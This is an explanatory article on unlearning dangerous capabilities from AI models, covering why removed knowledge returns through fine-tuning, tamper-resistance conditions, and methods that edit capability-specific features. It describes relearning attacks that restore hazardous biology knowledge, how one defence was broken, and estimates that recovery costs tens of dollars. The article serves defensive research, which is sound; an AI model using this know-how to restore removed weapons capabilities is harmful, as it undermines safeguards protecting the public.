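# Removing capabilities from AI models that reuse their features: how to stop them returning, and what it costs

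## Why reusable features let a removed capability return

Capability removal means making an AI model lack an ability, either by editing the model after training or by never teaching it the ability at all. Developers consider it for abilities they do not want to give everyone, such as detailed help with chemical or biological weapons. Removing an ability the model has already learned is called unlearning. Further training can bring an unlearned ability back, sometimes with a small fraction of the training it originally took. This is largely because much of the internal machinery behind any one skill in a large model also serves other skills, so it remains after the skill is gone.

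### Representations, features and transfer

A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers, each of which converts one list of numbers into another. The numbers that an input produces inside the network are the model's representation of that input. A feature is a direction or component of the representation that tracks some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a bracket in a program is still open. Later layers build their features from earlier ones. In a speech recogniser, early layers detect edges and frequency bands in the sound, and later layers combine these into phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and words.

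General, or shared, features serve many tasks, while specific features serve mainly the unwanted capability. A model that answers questions about poisons presumably uses general features for grammar and chemical vocabulary, and some specific ones for toxic doses. The boundary between the two kinds is unclear because dangerous and harmless material overlap.

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out whether a representation carries a given piece of information. They freeze the model, record its representations of a set of labelled inputs, and train a classifier to predict the labels using only weighted sums of the recorded numbers. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the information is present in a form that the model's later layers could easily use, though this doesn't show that they do use it.

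Developers usually train a large model in two stages. They first pretrain it on a broad body of data, at great expense, then fine-tune it on a smaller, narrower dataset to adapt it to some purpose. Here, as in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning means any parameter update that adapts a model to a downstream task, including methods that train only a small add-on.

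Fine-tuning works because of transfer, which means that what a model learned on one task carries over to another. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, summarises the theoretical explanation, which is that a model needs fewer examples to learn a new task if pretraining has produced a representation the task can share. A model learning from scratch has to find useful features and work out how to combine them, and finding them takes most of the data. A network may have billions of adjustable numbers, while a yes-or-no classifier on top of a 1,000-number representation has about a thousand. In one mathematical treatment that Barnett cites, the bound on the error has one term that shrinks with the square root of the number of pretraining samples and another that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples from the new task. Pretraining has already reduced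 the first term before anyone fine-tunes the model.

### How much data pretraining saves

The classic attempt to put a number on the saving came from OpenAI. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. They then worked out how much extra Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to match the pretrained one. They called this quantity the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that a simple power law described it:

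$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,(N)^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and $N$ is the number of model parameters. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were $k = 1.9\times10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

For a model with a billion parameters fine-tuned on a million characters of Python, about the length of two novels, $D_T \approx 1.9\times10^4 \times 12 \times 2{,}600 \approx 6\times10^8$. Pretraining on text was therefore worth about 600 million characters of Python, 600 times what the person doing the fine-tuning supplied. With ten million characters, the multiple drops to about 90, because a tenfold increase in $D_F$ raises $D_T$ by only half. So the saving, relative to the data supplied, is largest for the person with the least data. Making the model ten times larger multiplies $D_T$ by about 2.4.

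The formula's outputs are only order-of-magnitude estimates. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, Hernandez and colleagues measured a multiple of roughly 1,000, while the formula gives about 500. The law also holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce. With plentiful data, pretraining can hurt instead. Their small pretrained models never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough. They called this ossification and likened pretraining to a bad starting point from which the model has trouble recovering. It is an early sign that earlier training can make a network harder to train as well as easier, though they did not check whether better tuning would fix the problem.

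Two further results in the same paper matter for anyone removing a capability. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, with no Python, the new fitted constants give about two billion characters transferred instead of 600 million, for the same model and the same million characters. Pretraining on material close to the missing skill reduces the data needed to learn it. Hernandez and colleagues also worried that stray Python in their text might explain the transfer. Without any fine-tuning, their larger models performed as if Python made up 0.3% of the text dataset, so they deliberately added that much. If stray Python explained all the transfer, the effective amount should have doubled. It rose 4.5 times, and they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer. The increase also shows how much a small amount of directly relevant text can contribute.

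Later work has kept the idea of effective data and loosened the constants. Barnett pointed out that the 2021 law covered a single pair, English to Python. He fine-tuned 15 pretraining checkpoints of one 2.8-billion-parameter model on five datasets and fitted

$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $p$ the amount of pretraining and $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data. $E$ is error that no training can remove. $G$, the transfer gap, is the part of the fine-tuning burden that remains however long pretraining goes on. It ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia whose facts appear nowhere else. A cat's genome came out at a low 0.55, which Barnett attributes to there being little in it to learn, so a small gap does not always mean a close relationship.

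In *ATLAS* (2025), Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues ran 774 multilingual training experiments and modelled text in other languages as discounted extra data. Giving each important source language its own weight improved their fit to unseen language mixtures. Languages help each other more when they share a script, and some pairs interfere. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) refits the 2021 formula to models of heart signals. Fine-tuning saved data on all six tasks, but the exponent on model size was negative every time, so larger pretrained models saved relatively less, the reverse of the result for code. Hernandez and colleagues took a small value of the other exponent, $\alpha$, as a sign that two kinds of data are close, but in the heart-signal models the closest tasks had the largest values. The direction of the effect looks solid across these studies, but its size needs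 to be measured for each new pair of domains.

None of these formulas has a term for whether the new task is harmless. In the 2021 experiment, the developers had in effect left Python out of pretraining, and the general features learned from text cut the data needed to add it by a factor of several hundred. A dangerous skill that draws on ordinary scientific and linguistic features should need less data by a similar factor.

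### Two baseline methods of unlearning

Unlearning methods generally start from two datasets, a forget set representing what the model should lose and a retain set representing what it should keep.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the prediction error, or loss, on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers it. The model then becomes worse at predicting that text. The loss can rise without limit, and a long enough run damages the model in general, so practitioners stop early or mix in ordinary training on the retain set.

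RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the inside of the model. The developer picks a layer and draws one random direction $u$. Training then pushes the representation $h(x)$ of each forget-set input towards a fixed multiple of that direction, while holding retain-set representations near their values $h_0(x)$ in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h(x) - h_0(x)\|^2$$

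The constant $c$ sets how far RMU pushes the model's activations on the forbidden subject, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it protects everything else. Later layers then receive something close to noise on that subject, so the model's answers become incoherent. RMU usually changes the weights of only a few layers.

Neither objective includes a term for what happens when someone trains the model further, so a model can score well on either one and still easily relearn the removed capability.

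### Suppressed, erased and never learned

When a model fails every question on a subject, the capability may have been suppressed, erased or never learned, and testing the model's answers cannot show which. If the capability was suppressed, the model still has the features specific to it but no longer acts on them, so further training mostly needs to reconnect them. If it was erased, those specific features are gone, but the general features that the model uses for other work remain. If the model never learned the capability, it never had the specific features, but it still has whatever general features its other training produced.

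Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, observed a model go from suppression to erasure. They first used an artificial grammar, where they knew exactly what there was to learn. Its four levels of rules generate strings of 16 symbols, and at every level each symbol has six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They trained a small transformer (the standard language-model architecture) on the full grammar for a million steps, then fine-tuned it on strings that used only three of the six expansions. Nothing in the fine-tuning penalised the other three.

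The model soon stopped producing the deleted rules, whose share of its output fell from one half to nearly zero. But for orders of magnitude longer than that in training, swapping a kept rule in the input for its deleted synonym left the model's internal representation almost unchanged. When Luo and colleagues gave the model a string written partly in deleted rules, it still predicted the correct continuation about as well as the grammar allows. That ability decayed only much later, at about the time the representations began to shift.

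The proposed explanation is that the parameters move in two different ways. During suppression, successive updates point the same way, so the distance travelled grows in proportion to $\eta t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each update) and $t$ is the number of steps. Covering a given distance therefore takes time proportional to $1/\eta$. Afterwards the updates mostly fluctuate at random, so the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$ and the time needed is proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Across different learning rates, the output curves lined up under the $1/\eta$ scaling and the representation curves under the $1/\eta^2$ scaling. Modifying the loss so that it no longer acted on already-suppressed symbols did not change the slow decay, which is good evidence that continued suppression does not cause it.

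In the same experiments, a penalty that pulled the parameters back towards their pretrained values left suppression of the deleted rules intact but, when strong enough, preserved the rules' representations for the whole run. This is awkward for unlearning, because staying close to the original weights is a natural way to protect everything else the model knows. Weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero, made the representations disappear faster. But the slow drift that erodes them presumably also erodes any other feature the fine-tuning data doesn't use, including harmless ones.

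Luo and colleagues then tested relearning by training the model on the full grammar again. When they started after suppression but before the drift, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a randomly initialised network learned them. When they started from the latest point, only the top level was still relearned faster, and the lower three took longer than from scratch. These figures come from a single run. Slow relearning does not prove erasure, because relearning had begun to slow while linear probes could still recover the deleted rules' meaning almost perfectly. It slowed because continued fine-tuning had made those rules less and less probable, and undoing that suppression took training steps.

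A second experiment used real text. The researchers pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French from sentence to sentence, for 3.28 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They fine-tuned it on English alone. French all but vanished from its output well before 100 steps, or about 3.3 million tokens. The internal signs of French competence began to fade only after that point. They then retrained models from several stages on the bilingual text, alongside three comparison models, and tracked how well each predicted French:

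| Starting point | Condition of French | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| English-only fine-tuning, 100 steps | suppressed | almost immediate |
| English-only fine-tuning, 1,000 steps or more | largely erased | much slower, close to the English-pretrained model |
| Pretrained on English only | never learned | slow, but faster than from random weights |
| Random weights | no language at all | slowest |

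The third comparison, the original bilingual model, set the level of French to be regained. Features trained on English helped a model learn French faster even when it had never been trained on French. Relearning French would therefore still take less training than learning it from scratch, even if all the features specific to French were erased.

The evidence is weaker for larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two open code-writing models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to drop formatting habits such as indenting with tabs, and report a similar separation only in limited cases. They also induced forgetting only by fine-tuning on narrower data, without gradient ascent or RMU. They suggest that published cases of "unlearned" knowledge resurfacing involve models between the two timescales. This fits the evidence but is an interpretation.

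### What a lost language leaves in a speech model

In the bilingual experiment, long fine-tuning left French nearly as slow to relearn as if the model had never been trained on it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) measured what survives after much longer training on something else. They were interested in children adopted abroad, who lose their birth language but later relearn its sounds unusually quickly. To model this, they used speech recognisers with 109 million parameters and 12 encoder layers, which process the sound. They trained each model on English, French or German for up to 8,400 updates, long enough for basic proficiency, and then switched it abruptly to another of the three languages.

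Within 4,000 updates of switching from German to French training, the model was getting essentially nothing from German audio. Tested with its original German output stage, it predicted the next word fragment of German speech with 25.9% accuracy, compared with 25.4% when the internal signal from the audio was scrambled. Its French accuracy ended up within 0.1 percentage points of that of a model trained only on French.

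When retrained on German, the German-first models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than French-only models (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%). Models trained on English before French were a stricter comparison because they had also switched languages. The German-first models needed 12.8% fewer steps than those models, so most of the advantage depended on the earlier training on German specifically.

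The traces lay mainly in encoder layers 1 to 4, below the layers where phonemes are easiest to detect. Linear probes found more information about German sounds there than in French-only models, and those layers still arranged German recordings more like a German-trained model does. Layers 5 to 12 showed almost no such resemblance. The researchers also exchanged blocks of layers between German-first and French-only models. Exchanging the earliest block shrank the relearning advantage most, which is stronger evidence than the probes that the advantage comes from those layers. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that early features persist because revising a basic sound detector would disturb every layer built on it, whereas a word-level category can change without disturbing much else.

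A saving of 14% is modest, and a developer might gladly accept it after a removal. But the models had only partly learned their first language when they lost it, and more exposure did not always leave a larger trace. Averaged over the language pairs tested, the trace peaked at around 5,000 to 6,700 updates and then declined slightly. How the figure would change for a skill that a model had mastered is unknown. The trace's location may matter more than its size. Early features are among the most widely shared, so a developer who tries to remove them risks harming much else, and inspecting only the final layers could miss them.

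### Why released weights raise the stakes

How much relearning matters depends on who can do the training. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can screen the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, test the result, withdraw access or patch the model. Once it publishes the weights (the model's learned parameters), it loses control of every downloaded copy, and a fix discovered later protects only the people who choose to install it. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) notes that published weights let anyone add capabilities without the prohibitive cost of pretraining and without passing through a hosted service's filters, though those filters may be easy to evade.

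Fine-tuning has also become cheap. Chan and colleagues describe one technique, low-rank adaptation, that cut the number of parameters to train in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000, with little apparent loss of performance. Combining it with lower numerical precision reduced memory needs fifteenfold. In 2026, Li and colleagues described individual developers fine-tuning general models into specialist ones at relatively low cost.

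The same openness lets academic groups study how models work and lets communities adapt them to languages that no large company serves. Chan and colleagues weigh these benefits against the hazards. A model that nobody could retrain would be safe from relearning, but it would be useless for these purposes. A developer therefore has to track two quantities. Recovery cost is the number of steps or tokens, or the computation or money, needed to relearn the removed capability up to a stated level. Benign trainability is how well the altered model still learns from harmless fine-tuning. An early proof of concept by Henderson and colleagues aimed to make a harmful task as hard to learn as it would be for a randomly initialised network. The French results show that this target is demanding, since even a model that had never seen any French learned it faster than a randomly initialised network.

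## Deciding what must not return and what must stay trainable

A developer whose goal is to make a model "unable to help with biological weapons" cannot tell when they have met it. A checkable goal must specify a test, the highest score the model may reach on it, who might retrain the model, and what they could spend. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes stating such requirements the first of its five steps, ideally along with the threat actors and assumptions behind them. The goal must also cover what the model should still know and what other people should still be able to teach it, because otherwise a developer could meet it by ruining the model.

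### The immunization conditions

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions for a successful defence and called a model that meets them immunized. They had in mind models trained to refuse harmful requests, but the conditions also apply to capability removal if a test of the removed ability replaces their harmfulness score.

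**Resistance** concerns what harmful fine-tuning can achieve. Let $f(M_t)$ be the model's score on the test after $t$ steps of such training, and let $\phi$ be the highest score the developer will accept. The recovery time is the first step at which the score passes that limit:

$$\tau = \min\{t : f(M_t) > \phi\}$$

Resistance is strong if $\tau$ is infinite, so that no amount of fine-tuning succeeds, and weak if $\tau$ is only larger than the number of steps an attacker can run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) hold in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, which leaves weak resistance as the realistic aim.

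The value of $\tau$ depends heavily on how the attacker trains. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested published defences on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A model trained to resist tampering scored only 31% after 510 steps under one fine-tuning setting, but passed 60% after about 66 steps under another. A developer should therefore try many settings and report the shortest recovery time. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker who controls the settings and has a given training budget.

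**Stability** means that the altered model, before any further training, performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. It also should not become easier to misuse in other ways, such as through cleverly worded prompts.

**Generalization** means that the protection holds for data the developer did not use to build it. The attacker's data may be new examples from the same domain or, in a harder test, examples from a different one. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried both on a seven-billion-parameter chat model. They held back five of 14 harm categories while building their defence, then fine-tuned the model on each of the five. Its harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed at or below 0.14, while the undefended model scored between 0.40 and 0.81. But fine-tuning on a different collection of harmful questions could break the defence. So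 a developer who builds a forget set from virology papers should also test relearning from textbooks or laboratory manuals.

**Trainability** means that the altered model learns harmless tasks about as well as the original, in a similar number of steps. The test tasks should be ones that the original does badly before fine-tuning and much better afterwards, so that there is learning to compare. On one such task in *Representation Noising*, the original model's score rose from 0.19 to 0.83 and the defended model's from 0.20 to 0.83. The final scores were measured after one pass through the data, so they don't show whether the two models learned equally fast.

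Rosati, Wehner and colleagues called trainability optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But if a defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, people with harmless aims will want to break it, and any method they publish will be available to everyone.

### Three costs that developers should measure separately

Removing a capability can lower the model's current performance on general tests. It can also damage legitimate knowledge close to the removed capability (near-domain loss) and reduce the model's ability to learn harmless tasks later (benign trainability). Reports often give only the drop in general test performance and treat it as the only loss.

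General tests easily miss damage to subjects close to the removed one, because they average scores over many subjects. MMLU, a widely used exam, covers 57. If a model's virology score drops by 20 points and nothing else changes, the average over subjects falls by only 0.35 points, which looks like noise. A developer who removes knowledge of dangerous viruses therefore needs separate scores for the nearest legitimate subjects, such as immunology and vaccine design.

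Someone also has to decide which knowledge counts as legitimate. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) proposes comparing the unlearned model with a reference model trained without the forget set. Unlearning should leave alone any ability the reference model has. If only the unlearned model has an ability, some influence of the forget set remains. This rule is sensible for checking whether a model has forgotten particular documents, but it may be too lenient for a dangerous capability, because a model trained only on harmless text could still work out some of what the developer wants gone.

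A model can become impossible to fine-tune even when its general scores barely change. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies a signal by 2, and a developer replaces it with two layers that multiply by 20,000 and then by 0.0001. The output is the same, so test scores don't change. But if fine-tuning then raises the second number by 0.001, the two layers together multiply the signal by 22, whereas the same change to the original layer would have given 2.001. Training becomes unstable unless the steps are very small. If the developer makes the first number large enough, the only stable steps are too small to have any effect, even when the training data is harmless.

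Rosati, Zeng and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. With the multiplier set to a billion, scores on four general benchmarks each changed by at most one point. Those benchmarks don't measure whether the model can still be trained, however, and the researchers acknowledge that SpecDef "prevents training on all distributions", including harmless ones. In *Representation Noising*, the defended model kept its general scores and could still be trained on the tasks tested, so a defence does not have to block all training.

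### When a capability counts as recovered

The most natural standard for recovery is the performance of the unaltered model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used this standard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study of models that learn from amino-acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They removed viral proteins from the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins. They counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. This standard measures the effort needed to undo the removal completely, so it overstates the protection if a half-recovered model is already dangerous.

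A model retrained without the forget set is the baseline for a successful removal. If the altered model relearns the capability faster than the retrained model learns it, something specific to the capability probably survived. In the bilingual experiment described earlier, the baseline was the model pretrained only on English. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so *Position* recommends using the strongest reasonable substitute and stating openly what it is.

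Training a randomly initialised network on a task shows how hard the task is without pretraining, but the result can mislead when the test is shallow. In *Representation Noising*, such a network scored 0.86 for harmfulness after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful answers, while the real chat model scored 0.74 after the same training. The automatic classifier gave the random network a high score even though the network had only learned to mimic text from the dataset.

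Some researchers judge recovery against a fixed score instead of a reference model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues counted a capability as recovered at 60% on WMDP-bio, but the unaltered Llama model they tested started at 48% and needed between 10 and 93 steps to reach 60%, depending on the setting. Recovery times measured this way therefore include time spent teaching the model things it never knew.

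A definition should also state how much other performance the attacker may sacrifice, because an attacker who regains a dangerous skill but wrecks the model's general ability may have gained little. The protein models lost little other performance during recovery. In one with 650 million parameters, recovery cut the error on viral proteins by more than ten times as much as it raised the error on non-viral ones.

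### From training steps to dollars

Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure tampering in steps, tokens, computation and effort, with no agreed standard. Step counts are easy to report but hard to compare, because one step can process any number of tokens. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported that models pretrained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, or roughly 30,000 tokens a step. Maiwald and colleagues used 262,144 tokens a step, so 10,000 of their steps would have covered 2.6 billion tokens.

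Step counts can change even when a model's behaviour does not, so a model that takes more steps to train does not necessarily know less. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) took one of the filtered models and its unfiltered counterpart and rewrote their weights in equivalent forms that give the same outputs. Before the rewriting, the filtered model took a median of 150 updates to reach 60% on the training questions, and the unfiltered model took 125. Afterwards, the filtered model took 125 and the unfiltered model took 225. The runs were short and repeated only three times with one simple training method, so they do not settle how much filtering helps.

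Counting tokens removes the problem of step size but ignores that larger models need more computation per token. Some earlier studies timed relearning in seconds, according to *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), but those times depend on the hardware. Computation can be measured the same way across models, and a developer can convert it into money and compare it with an attacker's budget.

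Take the largest run against the filtered model, which used 305 million tokens on 6.9 billion parameters. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to work out how to change the weights. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (6.9\times10^{9}) \times (3.05\times10^{8}) \approx 1.3\times10^{19}.$$

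An H100, a chip widely used for AI training, can perform at most $9.89\times10^{14}$ operations per second. Real training runs reach only part of that, and Maiwald and colleagues assume 34%. The time needed is then

$$\frac{1.26\times10^{19}}{0.34 \times 9.89\times10^{14}} \approx 37{,}500\ \text{seconds} \approx 10.4\ \text{hours}.$$

At the 4 dollars an hour that they assume for renting the chip, the run costs about 42 dollars.

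Maiwald and colleagues reached a similar figure from reported running times. Four fine-tuning runs in the *Deep Ignorance* study took roughly 17 hours on two H200s, a related chip with more memory, which is 8.5 chip-hours per run. Maiwald and colleagues rounded this up to about ten and, at 5 dollars an hour, put the cost of one run at 50 dollars. For their own largest protein model, with three billion parameters, full recovery took between $14\times10^{18}$ and $24\times10^{18}$ operations, or 47 to 79 dollars. The range is wide because they tested that model at only four points during fine-tuning.

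These costs cover one successful run by someone who already has the data and knows how to train a model. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so leaving out the cost of data makes little difference for proteins. For other subjects, collecting and cleaning the data could cost far more than the computation, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. Some would-be attackers also lack the skill, and others will pay for failed attempts, but ten runs like the one above would cost only about 420 dollars. Model size affects the cost more. With the same number of tokens, a run on a model a hundred times larger would cost about 4,200 dollars, and the larger protein models also needed more tokens.

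Researchers often report resistance as a multiple of some baseline, but a multiple is informative only alongside the absolute cost. It can make a cheap recovery look expensive. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of fine-tuning steps have consistently undone unlearning. Suppose one safeguard on the 6.9-billion-parameter model fails after 50 steps and another after 10,000, with the same number of tokens per step. The second is 200 times as durable, but defeating it costs only about 42 dollars, compared with about 20 cents for the first. The same protection can look negligible against a larger baseline such as pretraining. Even the recovery that took the most tokens in the protein study used less than half a percent as many as pretraining.

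### Accidents, casual misuse and determined actors

Whether 42 dollars is enough depends on who the developer wants to stop. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a safety setting, which has no adversaries, from a security setting, where motivated people with varying skill and money try to defeat the protection. They leave out attackers who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch.

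In the safety setting, the concern is that someone will bring back unwanted behaviour without meaning to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) classes this as an accident risk, because fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safeguards. A developer can test for it by fine-tuning the model as customers do and checking whether the removed capability returns. Because nobody is trying to restore the capability, a modest obstacle to relearning it may be enough.

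In the security setting, a defence should be tested against the least resource-intensive attack a capable opponent could find. With a high enough multiplier, SpecDef made fine-tuning fail under all the ordinary settings tested, so it could be useful against accidents. But its inventors restored normal training when they attacked it on a model with 360 million parameters. The attack made the model up to about ten times larger, and at that size each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. They concluded that defences of this type can deter people with little skill or money but would not stop a state.

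Casual misuse falls between the two settings, and publishing the weights moves it closer to the second. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. An ordinary user may be unable to fine-tune anything, but can download a version that a professional team has already altered and released, so only one person has to recover the capability. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to plan for the most capable person willing to share the result, even if the main worry is casual misuse. This is somewhat less of a concern for the largest models, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

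For the security setting, a developer might set the following goal, in which the figures are invented. No attacker who spends less than $10,000 on computation can raise the model's score above 35% on a virology exam where the original scores 70%, even using any data an outsider could collect. The model's average on general tests falls by no more than one point, and its undergraduate biology score by no more than two. When fine-tuned on five harmless tasks, the model matches the fine-tuned original with at most 10% more training steps. At $4 an hour, $10,000 buys 2,500 hours on an H100, about 240 times as many as the run worked out above used. That run attacked a model whose pretraining data had been filtered, a safeguard that Maiwald and colleagues describe as the most tamper-resistant developed so far.

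## Finding and editing the features specific to a capability

A developer who has set such a goal must still choose which parts of the model to change. Gradient ascent and RMU, the baseline methods described earlier, lower the model's score on the forbidden subject without controlling which features they disturb. Several researchers now argue that the capability comes back so easily because most of the change falls on general features, which later training on related text soon repairs. They propose finding the features specific to the capability and editing only those.

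### What one forgotten fact takes with it

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) computed the weight change that would make a one-billion-parameter Llama model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the change that would do the same for Spain and Madrid. The two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Unlearning the French capital would therefore weaken the model's knowledge of the Spanish one about 84% as strongly.

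Gradient ascent makes "Paris" less likely by weakening many things at once, including the model's link between France and Paris, its understanding of "capital", and its expectation that an answer follows "is". The overlap fell to between 7% and 10% for more distant facts, such as what salt or diamond contains. It was also low for the same fact about France in some other languages, at 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese, so a developer who unlearns only in English may leave the knowledge available in other languages.

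The overlap comes from the way a network learns. Each layer multiplies an input representation $a$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Training computes an output gradient $g$, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in the layer's output, and builds the weight update from the products of the two over all tokens $t$:

$$\Delta W \propto \sum_t g_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

If two sentences produce similar values of $a$ and $g$, an update meant for one also changes the model's response to the other. In the capitals example, the representations just before the answer were nearly identical.

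### Measuring what a capability shares

Researchers use principal components to measure sharing across a whole subject. They run the forget set through the model, record the representations at one layer, and find the direction along which these vary most, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The researchers then measure how much the retain set's representations vary along the same directions, which shows how heavily the model uses them for ordinary text.

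Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Their forget set consisted of short sentences stating hazardous biological facts, and their retain set was ordinary biology text from the web. At layer 10 they found:

| Components, by rank | Share of forget-set variance | Share of retain-set variance | Retain-set share per component |
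|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 0.18% |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 0.09% |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 0.05% |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.04% |

Ordinary biology text varies about 12 times as much along one of the top ten directions as along one near the bottom of the table, so an edit to a top direction should do more collateral damage. Sondej and colleagues also report that the top 50 components carry 36.4% of retain-set variance. This is probably a share of the variance within the components they analysed, which would put the top 50 at roughly a tenth of the total variance. It cannot be a share of the total, because the top 100 carry only 14.4% of the total.

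The strongest components also look general when translated into words. In a smaller Llama model, these components made the model more likely to produce broad subject words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", or very common words such as "the". The weakest components did not translate into readable words, but the forget-set sentences that activated them most described details of particular experiments or strains.

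The researchers then looked at where training changes the weights. They simulated an attack by fine-tuning for 50 steps on forget-set text. Of the change within the analysed components, 34% was in the top 50, compared with 12.5% for an even spread over 400 components. Four standard unlearning methods put between 33% and 41% in the top 50, while RepSelect, the method Sondej and colleagues designed, put about 6% there. On a Qwen model of similar size, the attack and the standard methods put 50% to 62% of the change in the top 50, and RepSelect put about 4%.

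### Why shared edits do damage and then disappear

If this account is right, unlearning should do less damage to models with less overlap between subjects. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this prediction in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia with a technique that steers biology into a reserved part of the network. They varied the fraction of training that used the technique, from none to all, so the models differed in how much biology shared its representations with other subjects.

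Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from each model until its loss on biology had risen by the same amount. Under a form of gradient ascent, and under RMU, the models with the least overlap lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the model with the most. Under a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the model with the most overlap lost only 1.3 times as much as those with the least, a difference within the margin of error. Gradient ascent also did about a quarter as much damage to the models with the least overlap in medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology. The special training may have changed more than the overlap, but this is the best evidence so far that sharing features causes collateral damage. They did not test relearning.

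Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a mathematical explanation of why the edits are so easy to reverse. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the forget set's representations along component $k$. After $T_r$ steps of relearning, the fraction of the unlearning that has been reversed along that component is approximately

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

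where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose relearning has undone 90% of the change along a strong component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it has undone only about 2%, and getting to 90% there would take a hundred times as many steps. The formula rests on two simplifications. It treats the network as approximately linear around its starting point, and it assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same directions as the forget set. The measurements agree with it in broad terms. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the strongest components and substantially less along weak ones.

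Updates in ordinary unlearning also depend on the size of the representations, so they mainly change the strong components, where changes are easiest to undo.

This would explain why attackers can recover unlearned facts by training on different facts from the same subject. In an evaluation by Deeb and Roger that Xiao and colleagues cite, such training recovered more than 88% of the unlearned knowledge. The new facts presumably repair the shared features that unlearning damaged. This makes the old facts accessible again, because unlearning barely changed the features specific to them.

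### Three ways of leaving shared features alone

CIR, short for collapse of irrelevant representations, removes the shared part of each update before applying it. It works on the model's MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process one token at a time and seem to hold most factual knowledge. For each block, Sondej and Yang found the principal components of $a$ and $g$ on the forget set. They subtracted from every $a$ its part along the average $a$ and the top 24 components. They did the same to every $g$ with the average $g$ and the top 36 components, then multiplied the results to get the update. Any number of components from 12 to 48 worked about equally well.

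They had first considered protecting individual weights. In the capitals example, they used the fact about Italy and Rome to find the weights an update should not change, then checked for damage to the fact about Spain. That damage was still 33% as large as the intended effect on a paraphrase of the French fact. Protecting whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced the figure to 5%, because a shared feature affects an entire row or column.

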